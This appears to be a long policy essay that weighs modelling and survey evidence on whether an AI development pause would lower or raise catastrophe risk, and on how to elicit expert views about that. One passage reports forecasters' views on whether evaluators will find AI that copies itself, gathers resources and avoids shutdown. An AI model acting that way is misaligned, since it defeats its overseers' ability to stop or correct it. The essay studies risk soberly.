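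The follower starts six months behind the leader and makes safety progress half as fast. It gets about 81% of its initial progress from the leader's ideas. When the leader stops, the follower has less and less to copy as it closes the gap, so it takes 12 months to catch up.

### What a pause does in the model

The 75% covers only the risk from the leader's AI. The right comparison for a pause is the 80% probability of catastrophe when both countries race. The table also gives results for a climb that takes 36 months at full speed, and for a case where the follower's AI stays dangerous after the leader finishes.

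| | 18-month climb | 36-month climb | 18-month climb, follower's danger continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both countries race | 80% | 87% | 99% |
| Leader pauses alone for about 12 months | 29% | 49% | 94% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 6.7% | 26.1% | 79% |
| Both pause for 36 months | 2.3% | 10.3% | – |

Every pause in the table lowers the risk. In the main case, the leader's pause lowers it by 51 percentage points and a three-year mutual pause lowers it by 78. A 12-month mutual pause leaves the risk at 27%, only slightly below the 29% when the leader pauses alone, so almost all the extra benefit of a treaty comes from letting the pause last longer.

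Gan's main case assumes that the first country to finish ends the danger from both, perhaps by using its AI to defend against the other's. Without that assumption, two years of mutual restraint lower the risk by only 20 points (last column).

### If the leader pauses for too long

In Gan's model, a unilateral pause of more than 12 months lets the follower overtake the leader. Gan doesn't report the probability of catastrophe in that case, but a rough calculation with the same equations and parameters does not reverse the direction of the pause's effect on risk. By that calculation, if the leader paused for 36 months while the follower raced, the risk would be about 14%, lower than for the 12-month pause.

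Once the follower has nobody to copy, it competes weakly, because its own research runs at 13% of the leader's speed at the same capability and date. It would pass the paused leader after a year, but the leader would resume with far more chips and still finish first, in month 39.6. Even if the leader never resumed, the follower would need about four years to finish alone, and the risk would be roughly 63%, which is very high but still lower than in the race.

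These figures count only accidents and loss of control. In the 36-month case, the leading country would spend about two years behind its rival, which is the outcome Bessent fears. If catastrophe included domination by that rival, the same pause could raise the risk. The result would also change if the follower had as much computing power as the leader and good ideas of its own, because it could then finish during the pause.

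In Gan's model, some slowdowns lower the risk from the leader's AI but raise the world's risk when a follower is racing. One rule slows the leader just enough to keep its monthly hazard under a ceiling. It cuts the risk from the leader's AI from 75% to 65%, but raises the world's risk from 80% to 97%. Another rule makes the leader's researchers use an AI model that is many months old. It cuts the risk from the leader's AI from 75% to 68%, but raises the world's risk from 80% to 87%. Both rules slow the leader most near the end of its climb in capability, so it spends longer at the most dangerous levels while the follower catches up, and for a time two very dangerous systems exist at once.

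### If monitoring fails

Chips keep accumulating during a mutual pause, so the later a follower starts cheating, the faster it catches up. It would need 12 months to reach the frozen frontier if it began cheating on the first day, 8.6 months if it began after a year, and 5.7 months if it began after two years. Inspectors have to detect the cheating in time for the leader to respond.

Gan models this as a game in which each country does best if it advances secretly while the other waits, but both prefer a mutual pause to a race. At the start, inspections can sustain the pause with only a 32% chance of catching a cheat within the year, because a country that is caught ends up back in the race. As the time to respond shrinks, the inspections have to become more intensive. In month 18.9 they would cost more than the countries gain by cooperating, and the agreement could no longer hold.

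Halving the cost of inspections extends the agreement to month 31.8. Taking two months to respond to a violation shortens it to month 10.9. If the countries start out equal and a one-year head start would be decisive, the agreement lasts 12.4 months. If a six-month head start would be decisive, it can't begin. By comparison, Plan A's second pause is meant to last five years.

Those dates assume that governments see a race as moderately risky (40%). If they see the risk as 80%, the model's own figure, a leader that discovered cheating would rather keep waiting than start a race, so its threat to race is not credible. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research have made a race less deadly, and the agreement can hold only from month 6.1 to 10.4.

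A failed agreement still carries less risk than an immediate race. If both countries complied for 18.9 months and then resumed together, the risk would be the same as for a planned pause of that length, between 7% and 27%. If the follower cheated from the first day and nobody noticed for 36 months, the risk would be about 14%, the same as if the leader had paused alone for 36 months. That is six times the 2.3% risk under full compliance but far below the 80% risk of an immediate race.

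### The value of a month

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a simple condition gives the sign for a lab that has no rival. The lab pauses, then carries on exactly as it would have done. Each month of the pause changes the total hazard in two ways, and the pause lowers the risk if

m × A > w

where m is the safety knowledge gained in a month, A is all the hazard still ahead, and w is the monthly hazard of the models in use while the lab waits. At the start of the climb, m is 0.086, A is 1.386 and w is only 0.002, so a month of waiting removes about 50 times as much hazard as it adds. Near the end, the models in use are dangerous and little of the climb remains for new knowledge to protect. With ordinary safety research, a pause that starts after month 15.9 of the 18 raises the risk.

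In the model's default case, a 12-month pause works best if it starts on the first day. This weakens the case for a surgical pause, whose defenders count on researchers learning more from stronger models. The best start moves to month 9.2 if safety research is three times as productive at the end of the rise in AI capabilities as at the start, and half of what researchers learn early on is no longer useful by the end. Neither change alone makes much difference, and even together they don't favor waiting until the last moment.

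A pause can lower the risk even if safety research teaches nothing and m is zero. The lab resumes with more chips, so it passes through the later levels faster and spends less time exposed at each. The condition on m leaves out this growth in chips, so it implies that waiting without learning only adds danger. Without learning, a 12-month pause on the first day lowers the risk by 4.7 points, while one that starts after month 12.8 raises it.

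So in these equations, the overhang makes a pause safer. After a 36-month pause, the leader gains in 3.6 months the capability that would otherwise have taken 18 months, which is the kind of jump Belrose feared. Gan assumes that each step in capability is equally dangerous however fast a lab takes it, but concedes that catching up could add risk if danger rises more than in proportion to speed. I think most people who worry about overhang would reject Gan's assumption.

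In the long pauses, though, safety learning outweighs every other effect. Three years of it cut the hazard about 800-fold, on the assumption that researchers never run out of things to learn from a frozen AI model. Belrose thought they would run out quickly. If studying today's models could remove at most half of the later hazard, the single lab's risk would still be about 50% once it resumed development, however long the pause lasted.

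A lab could also gain some of this knowledge without pausing. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) finds that moving chips from customers to safety researchers early in the climb cuts one lab's risk from 75% to 51% without delaying any new capability. A 12-month pause starting on the first day, with the capability researchers' chips moved to safety, cuts it to 15%. Part of the benefit that people credit to a pause may therefore come from the extra safety work.

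### Competing labs

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, three labs in one country compete for a commercial prize. Each gains customers by finishing early but counts only a third of the danger it adds, so all three race and the risk of catastrophe is 75%. A rule binding all of them, set to maximize their joint profits, would lengthen development from 18 months to 69 and cut the risk to 6%.

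If one lab adopts that pace alone, the others slow down only part of the way, cutting the share of their chips used for capability research from 50% to 35%. The risk falls to 57%, a drop about a quarter as large as the one under the common rule. This gives some support to Coxon's view that careful labs are driving the race, but the result depends on the size of the prize. When one lab slows a little, its rivals slow too if the prize is large and speed up if it is small. Gan's main case is exactly at the boundary between these two responses.

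All three labs in this model are equally careful, which excludes the main displacement argument, that a lab that slows down can let a more reckless one take the lead. A common rule lowers the labs' risk only because time produces safety knowledge. Without that learning, neither the labs nor a regulator setting a common pace would want to slow down.

### When would a country want to pause?

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when self-interest would lead two rival states to a moratorium on superintelligence. Each state either pauses or races. If there is no catastrophe, winning the race is worth 1 and losing it is worth 1 − W, where W measures how much the winner gains at the loser's expense. A catastrophe is worth −C, and C can exceed 1 because extinction may be far worse than victory is good.

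If the states are equally capable, the winner takes everything (W = 1), and both are fairly sure what it takes to build superintelligence, the formulas give two thresholds. When a catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as victory is good, each state races whatever the other does. When it is more than 8.9 times as bad, each pauses even if the other races. Between the two thresholds, the states are in Carlsmith's stag hunt, and the outcome depends on trust. Doubling their uncertainty lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because racing becomes a less reliable way to get ahead.

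A fourth possibility, when one state is well ahead, is that the leader pauses because it is likely to win anyway, while the follower races because it sees this as its only chance to win.

The outcome depends on how bad governments believe a catastrophe would be. Roussel and colleagues argue that this perceived severity is rising, citing expert statements, polls and the safety institutes that governments have set up since 2023. Trump's remarks this fall show that a government can also dismiss the danger. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 letter.

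The model can't show whether a pause lowers the risk, because the result depends on the risks it assumes. It assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and pausing carries none. If both states race, the risk is 15%. If one pauses, the other wins about 82% of the time and the risk falls to 12%. But if the rival's AI carried a 25% risk and the odds of winning stayed the same, a pause by the more careful state would raise the risk from 20% to 20.4%.

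### Which assumptions set the sign

Models like these can show which disagreements matter. Two people who argue about a pause can put their own beliefs into the equations and see whether the result switches between help and harm, and a belief that never switches it isn't worth arguing about. For example, if the full-speed risk is 25% instead of the 75% Gan starts with, the common rule for labs still lowers it, to 3.8%, though the benefit is smaller.

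Gan's model can't show the true probability of catastrophe with or without a pause. Gan says its inputs describe a scenario and are not estimates. The most important input, the speed of safety learning, comes from the AI Futures Project's judgment that a year's delay would cut the risk from 75% to 40%. Because the model was fitted to that judgment, it was bound to find that an early pause helps, so its results are not independent evidence that one would.

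The table lists the assumptions that shift a pause's effect on the risk toward lowering it ("down") or raising it ("up").

| Assumption | Direction | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Studying today's models makes much stronger ones safer | Down | Knowledge gained in the pause protects the whole climb |
| Researchers soon run out of things to learn from frozen models | Up | More waiting adds exposure but little protection |
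| The pause starts while models are still weak | Down | Waiting is nearly harmless and most of the danger lies ahead |
| The pause starts near the end of the climb | Up | The models in use are already dangerous |
| Each step in capability is equally dangerous at any speed | Down | A fast rebound shortens exposure |
| Fast steps are much more dangerous than slow ones | Up | The overhang makes the rebound deadly |
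| All the leading developers pause | Down | The pause can last longer without anyone losing the lead |
| The rivals that continue are more reckless | Up | The most dangerous developer is more likely to finish first |
| Followers depend on copying the leader | Down | They slow down when the leader stops |
| Followers have ample chips and ideas of their own | Up | They can finish during the pause |
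| Other labs slow down when one does | Down | One lab's restraint spreads |
| Other labs speed up when one slows down | Up | They offset part of its restraint |
| Inspections are cheap and responses are quick | Down | A mutual pause holds for longer |
| The first country to finish ends the danger from the rest | Down | The leader's extra safety work then protects everyone |
| Catastrophe includes domination by a rival or permanent stagnation | Up | A pause can make both more likely, and the models count neither |

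## How should experts be asked so that disagreement over the sign shows?

Experts who hold opposite assumptions about rivals, overhang or the value of safety research will often disagree about whether a pause would raise or lower risk. How researchers word the question and report the answers determines whether that disagreement shows.

Suppose researchers ask ten experts how a two-year pause would change the risk of catastrophe. The answers, in percentage points, are −8, −6, −5, −4, −2, 0, 0, +3, +5 and +7. Five experts expect the pause to lower the risk, two expect no change and three expect it to raise the risk. The mean and the median are both −1, the same as if all ten had answered −1.

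The response scale can hide the disagreement before anyone calculates an average. If the researchers ask how much a pause would reduce the risk, and the lowest answer is "no reduction", the three experts who expect a pause to raise the risk can't say so. They tick "no reduction", and their estimates of +3, +5 and +7 are recorded as zeros. The researchers then report a mean reduction of 2.5 points, and readers can't tell that some experts expected harm.

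| What the researchers report | Result | What a reader would conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Mean or median on a scale open in both directions | −1 point | A pause would help a little |
| Mean on a scale that starts at "no reduction" | −2.5 points | A pause would help more than a little |
| Shares by sign | 50% lower, 20% no change, 30% higher | Experts disagree about the direction |

The scale should therefore run in both directions from zero, and the question should mention both, for example by asking whether a pause would "lower, raise or not change" the risk. AI Impacts has used a two-sided format for a broader question. Its survey asks researchers to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes of advanced AI, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad" (Manifold, *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI*). Optimists and pessimists can both answer it honestly.

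Even on a two-sided scale, the average effect can change sign depending on whether it is measured in percentage points or as a ratio. Suppose one expert thinks a pause would cut the risk from 20% to 15%, and another thinks it would raise the risk from 0.1% to 0.2%. The average change is −2.45 percentage points, so the pause seems to help. But the first expert multiplies the risk by 0.75 and the second by 2, and the geometric mean of those factors is about 1.22, so the pause seems to raise the risk by 22%. Both calculations are legitimate, but the shares by sign, one expert each way, are the same in either unit.

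For these reasons researchers should publish a histogram and the shares by sign beside any average. A histogram also shows whether experts form two opposed camps or a loose cluster around −1. But ten experts are too few to estimate the shares precisely. If these ten were a random sample, the true share expecting harm could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%. If 30 out of 100 expected harm, the range would be about 21% to 40%.

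### When one person expects both

An expert might see a 60% chance that a pause lowers the risk by 10 percentage points and a 40% chance that it raises the risk by 15. The expected change is (0.6 × −10) + (0.4 × 15) = 0. If a survey asks only for the expected change, this expert gives the same answer as a colleague who is sure that a pause would do nothing.

The two experts out of ten who answered zero could be one of each kind, and the difference matters for policy. The colleague has no reason to care whether governments study pauses, but the uncertain expert has a strong one, because finding out which case holds would be worth either 10 or 15 points of risk.

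The remedy is to ask separately about direction and size. The researchers first ask for the chance that the pause lowers the risk, leaves it roughly unchanged, and raises it, with the three adding up to 100%. They then ask how large the change would be if the pause helped, and how large if it harmed. The single number follows from these answers:

risk effect = (chance it harms × size of the harm) − (chance it helps × size of the help)

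The extra questions also let researchers distinguish disagreement between experts about the sign from each expert's own uncertainty about it. Suppose the five experts with negative answers each see a 25% chance of harm, the three with positive answers each see a 75% chance, and the two at zero see chances of 0% and 40%. The average chance of harm across the ten is then 39%, although only 30% of them expect harm on balance. If every expert were certain, the average would be exactly 30%.

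Researchers could go further and ask for a whole probability distribution. Goldstein and Rothschild (2014), in *Lay understanding of probability distributions*, controlled what information each person saw, so that every question had a right answer. People who built the whole distribution on a graphical interface answered more accurately than people who used the standard method, and irrelevant details of presentation seemed to affect their answers less. But participants were describing information they had been given, whereas nobody has observed the results of an AI pause. The study is a reason to think the graphical format would record experts' beliefs faithfully, but the format can't make those beliefs more accurate.

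In *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* (2024), Zhu, Petrov and colleagues describe two ways to ask for a distribution. Researchers can ask for the probability that a quantity falls in each of several ranges, or for quantiles, such as the value that the quantity has a 90% chance of staying below. Ranges suit a question about a pause better, because researchers can put a boundary on either side of zero and read the chances of help and harm directly from the answers.

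### Describing the pause

The ten experts were asked only about "a two-year pause", so they may have pictured different ones. Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, argues that conditional forecasts need to be as specific as contracts on a betting exchange, and lists five things to fix:

- the event the forecast assumes
- the outcome and how severe it must be
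- the deadline
- the places and people it covers
- what part AI must play in causing the outcome

In Abaluck's example, OpenAI releases GPT-7 before June 2028 without certain biosecurity safeguards. The forecaster estimates the chance that, by June 2029, an AI-assisted biological incident kills at least a million people worldwide and access to GPT-7 is a substantial cause.

Abaluck's proposal also shows why the event has to be a pause. He wants AI models with inside access to every frontier lab to forecast the danger if development continues. A high forecast would trigger regulation, most naturally a pause, which would end when the forecast danger of resuming had fallen for a fixed period. But a 30% risk if development continues doesn't show that a pause would help, since the risk with a pause might be 25% or 35%. Abaluck concedes this, writing that forecasts of a policy's effects are more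 relevant to a decision but depend heavily on the policy's details.

The question should specify what the governments or companies imposing the pause decide, including who stops, what they stop, for how long, who checks and what ends the pause. It should leave open how everyone else responds. Including the assumption that rivals would carry on at full speed would remove one of the main things experts disagree about. The question should also specify that the pause starts on a given date for reasons unrelated to any new sign of danger, so that experts estimate the effect of imposing it.

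Asking each expert about several versions of a pause shows how much of the disagreement comes from experts having different kinds of pause in mind. The table gives invented answers from ten experts, each asked about every version. In the mutual version, every country with enough chips stops training and complies. In the leaky version, secret projects with 2% of the world's AI chips keep training. In the unilateral version, only American companies stop.

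| Version of the two-year pause | Experts who say it lowers the risk | No change | Raises the risk | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual | 8 | 0 | 2 | −3.8 points |
| Leaky | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Unilateral | 3 | 2 | 5 | +2 points |

Only two experts still expect harm from a mutual pause that everyone obeys. They hold different beliefs about AI from the other eight, and a clearer definition won't change their answers. The third expert who expected harm from the vaguer pause must have been thinking of something like the unilateral version. The average is most misleading in the leaky row, where the mean is zero although four experts expect harm and four expect benefit.

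An expert's view of whether a pause would raise or lower the risk can depend on the definition of catastrophe, so the form should state one definition for each probability it asks for. Asking separately about extinction, the death of 10% of humanity and permanent stagnation would show which experts think a pause would raise the risk of one and lower the risk of another.

Numbers alone wouldn't show why the experts differ. *The rationale-shaped hole at the heart of forecasting* argues that forecasters' reasons and models are often worth more than their numbers, and that most of this value goes to waste. Each expert should write a few sentences on the main way a pause would lower the risk and the main way it would raise it. Two people who haven't seen the numbers can then sort the reasons by mechanism, such as more time for safety research, overhang, displacement or a permanent ban. If most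 of those who expect harm cite displacement, a mutual pause would address their concern. If most cite overhang, they would want to know how the pause ends.

### Very small probabilities

Many experts put the risk so low that rounding can hide or exaggerate the effect they expect a pause to have. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100. A superforecaster who gave that estimate and thought a pause would halve the risk would lower it to 0.19%. On a slider that accepts only whole percentages, both figures become 0%, so the pause seems to have no effect. A fall from 0.6% to 0.4%, however, becomes a fall from 1% to 0%.

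The tournament's organizers found a far larger effect when they surveyed 912 college graduates from the general public. Asked for a percentage, the graduates gave a median 2% chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, between the superforecasters' answer and the experts' 3%. The organizers then showed the same people ten events of known probability, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn growing up to be a US president (1 in 10 million). When they asked for the risk as "1 in X", the median answer was 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower than the first answer.

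Luisa Rodriguez interviewed Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, about this result in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Karger thinks most people don't know how to think about probabilities like one in a million, so comparisons should help them. During the interview, Rodriguez first guessed that a person's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below one in a million. When Karger told her the figure for lightning, she changed her guess to one in 70,000, and Karger said the answer was around one in 50,000.

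Listing events for comparison can also shift answers toward the probabilities of those events. In a follow-up, Karger's team removed the rarest events from the list, and several people chose the lowest probability left, perhaps meaning only that the risk was tiny. The original experiment changed the list of comparisons and the "1 in X" format together, so it's unclear which mattered more. Karger's team had not yet run the experiment on superforecasters or experts, whose answers would probably change less because they have thought more about the numbers.

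The most important precaution is to ask for the risk with a pause and the risk without one side by side, in the same format. If researchers asked for the risk without a pause as a percentage and the risk with one as "1 in X", the public's answers could fall from 2% to 1 in 30 million because of the format alone, and a pause would seem to remove almost all the risk. When both answers use the same format, a distortion that shrinks them by the same factor doesn't change which is larger, so the shares of experts who think a pause would raise or lower the risk should be more reliable than averages. Nobody has tested this for a pause.

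Researchers could easily test whether the question format affects how many experts expect a pause to raise the risk. In the survey behind *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), some respondents were given a date and asked how likely an event was by then, while others were given a probability and asked for the date. A survey about a pause could ask half the experts, chosen at random, for the probability of catastrophe with a pause and without one, and ask the other half whether a pause would raise or lower the risk and by how much. If 30% of one half and 10% of the other expect a pause to raise the risk, the format is responsible for much of the disagreement. Asking a few people both ways would catch slips, such as someone who says a pause would lower the risk but gives a higher probability of catastrophe with a pause than without one.

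### Putting two sides together

Once a survey has found a split, researchers can bring the two sides together to try to find out why they disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute did this for disagreement over the size of AI risk in April and May 2023, in what it calls an adversarial collaboration. It recruited 11 people skeptical of the risk and 11 concerned about it. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters and two were experts on AI or related subjects. The concerned participants were all experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement.

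For eight weeks the participants read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants had to understand each other's reasons and look for cruxes, which are questions that would mostly be answered by 2030 and whose answers would most change people's estimates of the risk.

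The two sides' forecasts changed little. The median skeptic's probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. The institute considered four explanations for the gap.

1. The participants hadn't engaged with each other or understood the arguments. The evidence was moderately against this, since each side could summarize the other's case well.
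2. They expected different things in the next few years. This explained little. The institute estimated that one of the best cruxes would close about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 of 22.7 points for the median pair.
3. They expected different things in the long run. This had substantial support. Both groups thought AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100, but the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median skeptic by 2450.
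4. They saw the world differently. Skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to large mammals when humans arrived. This also had support.

One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown. According to Karger, the skeptics gave this about a 1% chance, but said such a finding would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%. Most of the other top cruxes differed between the groups. The concerned participants cared most about alignment research, and the skeptics about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power.

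A collaboration on pauses would have to recruit people by whether they expect a pause to raise or lower the risk. Choosing them by how much they worry, as the institute did, could miss the disagreement. A skeptic who expects AI to take over in 2450 may well think a pause in 2027 changes nothing. The collaboration would then compare people who expect a benefit with people who expect no change, and would include nobody who expects harm. Belrose and Barnett do expect harm, but their reasons are quite different from the median skeptic's.

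Karger suggested that people who disagree about the risk by a factor of ten might still agree about policies. That could be true of some pauses, and a collaboration on the sign would test whether it is, though it probably wouldn't produce a consensus. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion in the 2022 tournament didn't materially move either side, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments. Researchers also couldn't simply trust the side with the better record, because the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found no correlation between forecasters' short-run accuracy in the tournament and their beliefs about existential risk.

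### Ranking questions by what they would change

The institute's other method starts with individual interviews. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk. Each interviewee estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, with extinction defined as fewer than 5,000 people surviving. The interviewees then named events, each at least 10% likely, that would change their estimate a lot. Later events could depend on earlier ones, so each interview produced a branching tree.

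The team turned these events into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and how high they would put the extinction risk if it did or didn't happen. The team used these estimates to calculate each question's value of information, which measures how much a forecaster expects to learn from the answer. An event that would greatly change forecasters' risk estimates still scores low if it almost certainly won't happen. The skeptics gave the METR finding a 1% chance, so the question had little value of information for them, even though the finding would raise their risk estimate tenfold.

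To make scores comparable, the team expressed each as a percentage of what a forecaster would gain from knowing for certain whether AI would cause extinction. The best question from the interviews, about AI causing large-scale deaths and governments responding ineffectually, scored 6.34%. The best of ten popular questions from forecasting websites scored 0.28%. Among questions with answers due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the websites. The sample was small and the work was slow. McCaslin and colleagues recommend writing only one or two questions per interview.

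One of the popular questions, about restrictions on computing power, scored only 0.13%. A forecaster unsure whether a pause would raise or lower the risk would also give it a low score, so the result doesn't show that these forecasters thought such restrictions unimportant. For the expert with a 60% chance of −10 and a 40% chance of +15, learning that a pause had begun would not change the expected risk.

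A tree of questions can reveal effects that cancel out in the answer to a single question. The first question would be whether a given pause begins, and the second would be about something that decides whether it works, such as whether inspectors catch secret projects early. An expert who starts from a 20% risk might put it at 10% if the pause begins and inspectors catch those projects early, and at 35% if it begins and they don't. Learning that the pause had begun could leave this expert's estimate at 20%, while learning whether the inspectors had succeeded would change it a lot.

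For a dispute about sign, researchers should also rank questions by the chance that the answer would reverse it. An expert who puts the risk effect at +3 might consider two questions:

| | If yes | If no | Average expected movement | Chance of changing sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question A | 20% chance, effect becomes −1 | 80% chance, effect becomes +4 | 1.6 points | 20% |
| Question B | 25% chance, effect becomes +9 | 75% chance, effect becomes +1 | 3 points | None |

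The answer to question B would change the expert's estimate almost twice as much, but the expert would oppose the pause on this ground whatever that answer was. Only the answer to question A could change the expert's mind about whether a pause raises or lowers the risk. A survey team with time for one question should choose B to learn how much is at stake, or A to learn whether the two sides could ever agree.

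### Why a betting market could give the wrong sign

In a prediction market, traders buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 12 cents suggests a 12% probability. A conditional market returns everyone's money unless some other event happens first. One could try to estimate how a pause would affect risk by running one market on catastrophe that counts only if there is a pause and another that counts only if there isn't, then taking the difference between their prices.

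In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, the blogger Dynomight argues that this fails because prices conditional on a decision don't measure the decision's effect. Dynomight imagines markets on nuclear war with and without an American no-fly zone over Ukraine. Traders would consider the danger of combat with Russia, but also that a president who declared a no-fly zone might be inclined to make other dangerous decisions. *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a post from 2015, makes the same argument with an invented example in which Kim Jong-un's hold on power affects both an American election and the chance of a nuclear attack.

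If governments pause only after an alarm, a market can make a helpful pause look harmful. It can just as easily make a harmful pause look helpful. Suppose the United States and China will pause if and only if they trust each other. If they trust each other, the risk is 10% without a pause and 12% with one. If they don't, the risk is 25%. The prices would be 12 cents with a pause and 25 cents without, so the pause would seem to lower the risk by 13 percentage points when it actually raises it by 2.

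Robin Hanson, the economist who proposed using such markets to make decisions, calls this problem *Decision Selection Bias* and thinks organizers can manage it. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, he recommends letting people with inside information trade and announcing the time of the decision just beforehand. With a pause, traders would then have seen any alarm before they set the final prices, so the prices in both markets would reflect it. But officials who knew of secret evidence would have to be free to bet on it, which few governments would allow.

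Hanson also notes that the bias disappears when the decision is made at random. A government is unlikely to draw lots over whether to halt frontier AI, but a company that had already decided on a delay could draw lots between six weeks and twelve. Markets on the results of its next safety tests could then show what the extra six weeks had achieved.

Dynomight argues that promising to obey the market doesn't solve the problem, because traders get their money back on whichever option loses. Suppose a contract on each option pays $1 if there is no catastrophe, and a trader with the 60/40 view thinks the risk is 20% without a pause. The contract on continued development is worth 80 cents to this trader. The pause contract is worth 90 cents if a pause helps and 65 cents if it harms, which also averages 80 cents. But if the trader expects others to discover which is true before the market closes,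 the pause contract is worth 90 cents, because the trader expects a refund if a pause would harm. The pause contract would then have the higher price because the effect of a pause is so uncertain. One commenter on Dynomight's post replied that this incentive fades once an option looks likely to win, so the best policy might still win even if the market's prices were wrong.

A trader who correctly predicts that AI will kill everyone can never collect, so market prices would be too low both with and without a pause, and the difference between them would shrink toward zero. Markets on smaller disasters would avoid this problem, but a pause could affect the risk of those disasters differently from the risk of extinction.

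Some existing markets are even easier to misread. Manifold's *If humanity is still alive in 2035, what will be the reason?* put "effective international moratorium" at 17%, behind an AI winter at 33% and benign superintelligence at 27%. The rules assume that continued AI development leads to catastrophe by default, so a trader who rejects that has no natural way to say that a moratorium would be harmful. Even for those who accept it, the price combines how well a moratorium would work with how likely one is. If catastrophe had a 50% chance without a moratorium and no chance with one, but a moratorium had only a 5% chance of being adopted, it would account for less than 10% of the futures in which humanity survives.
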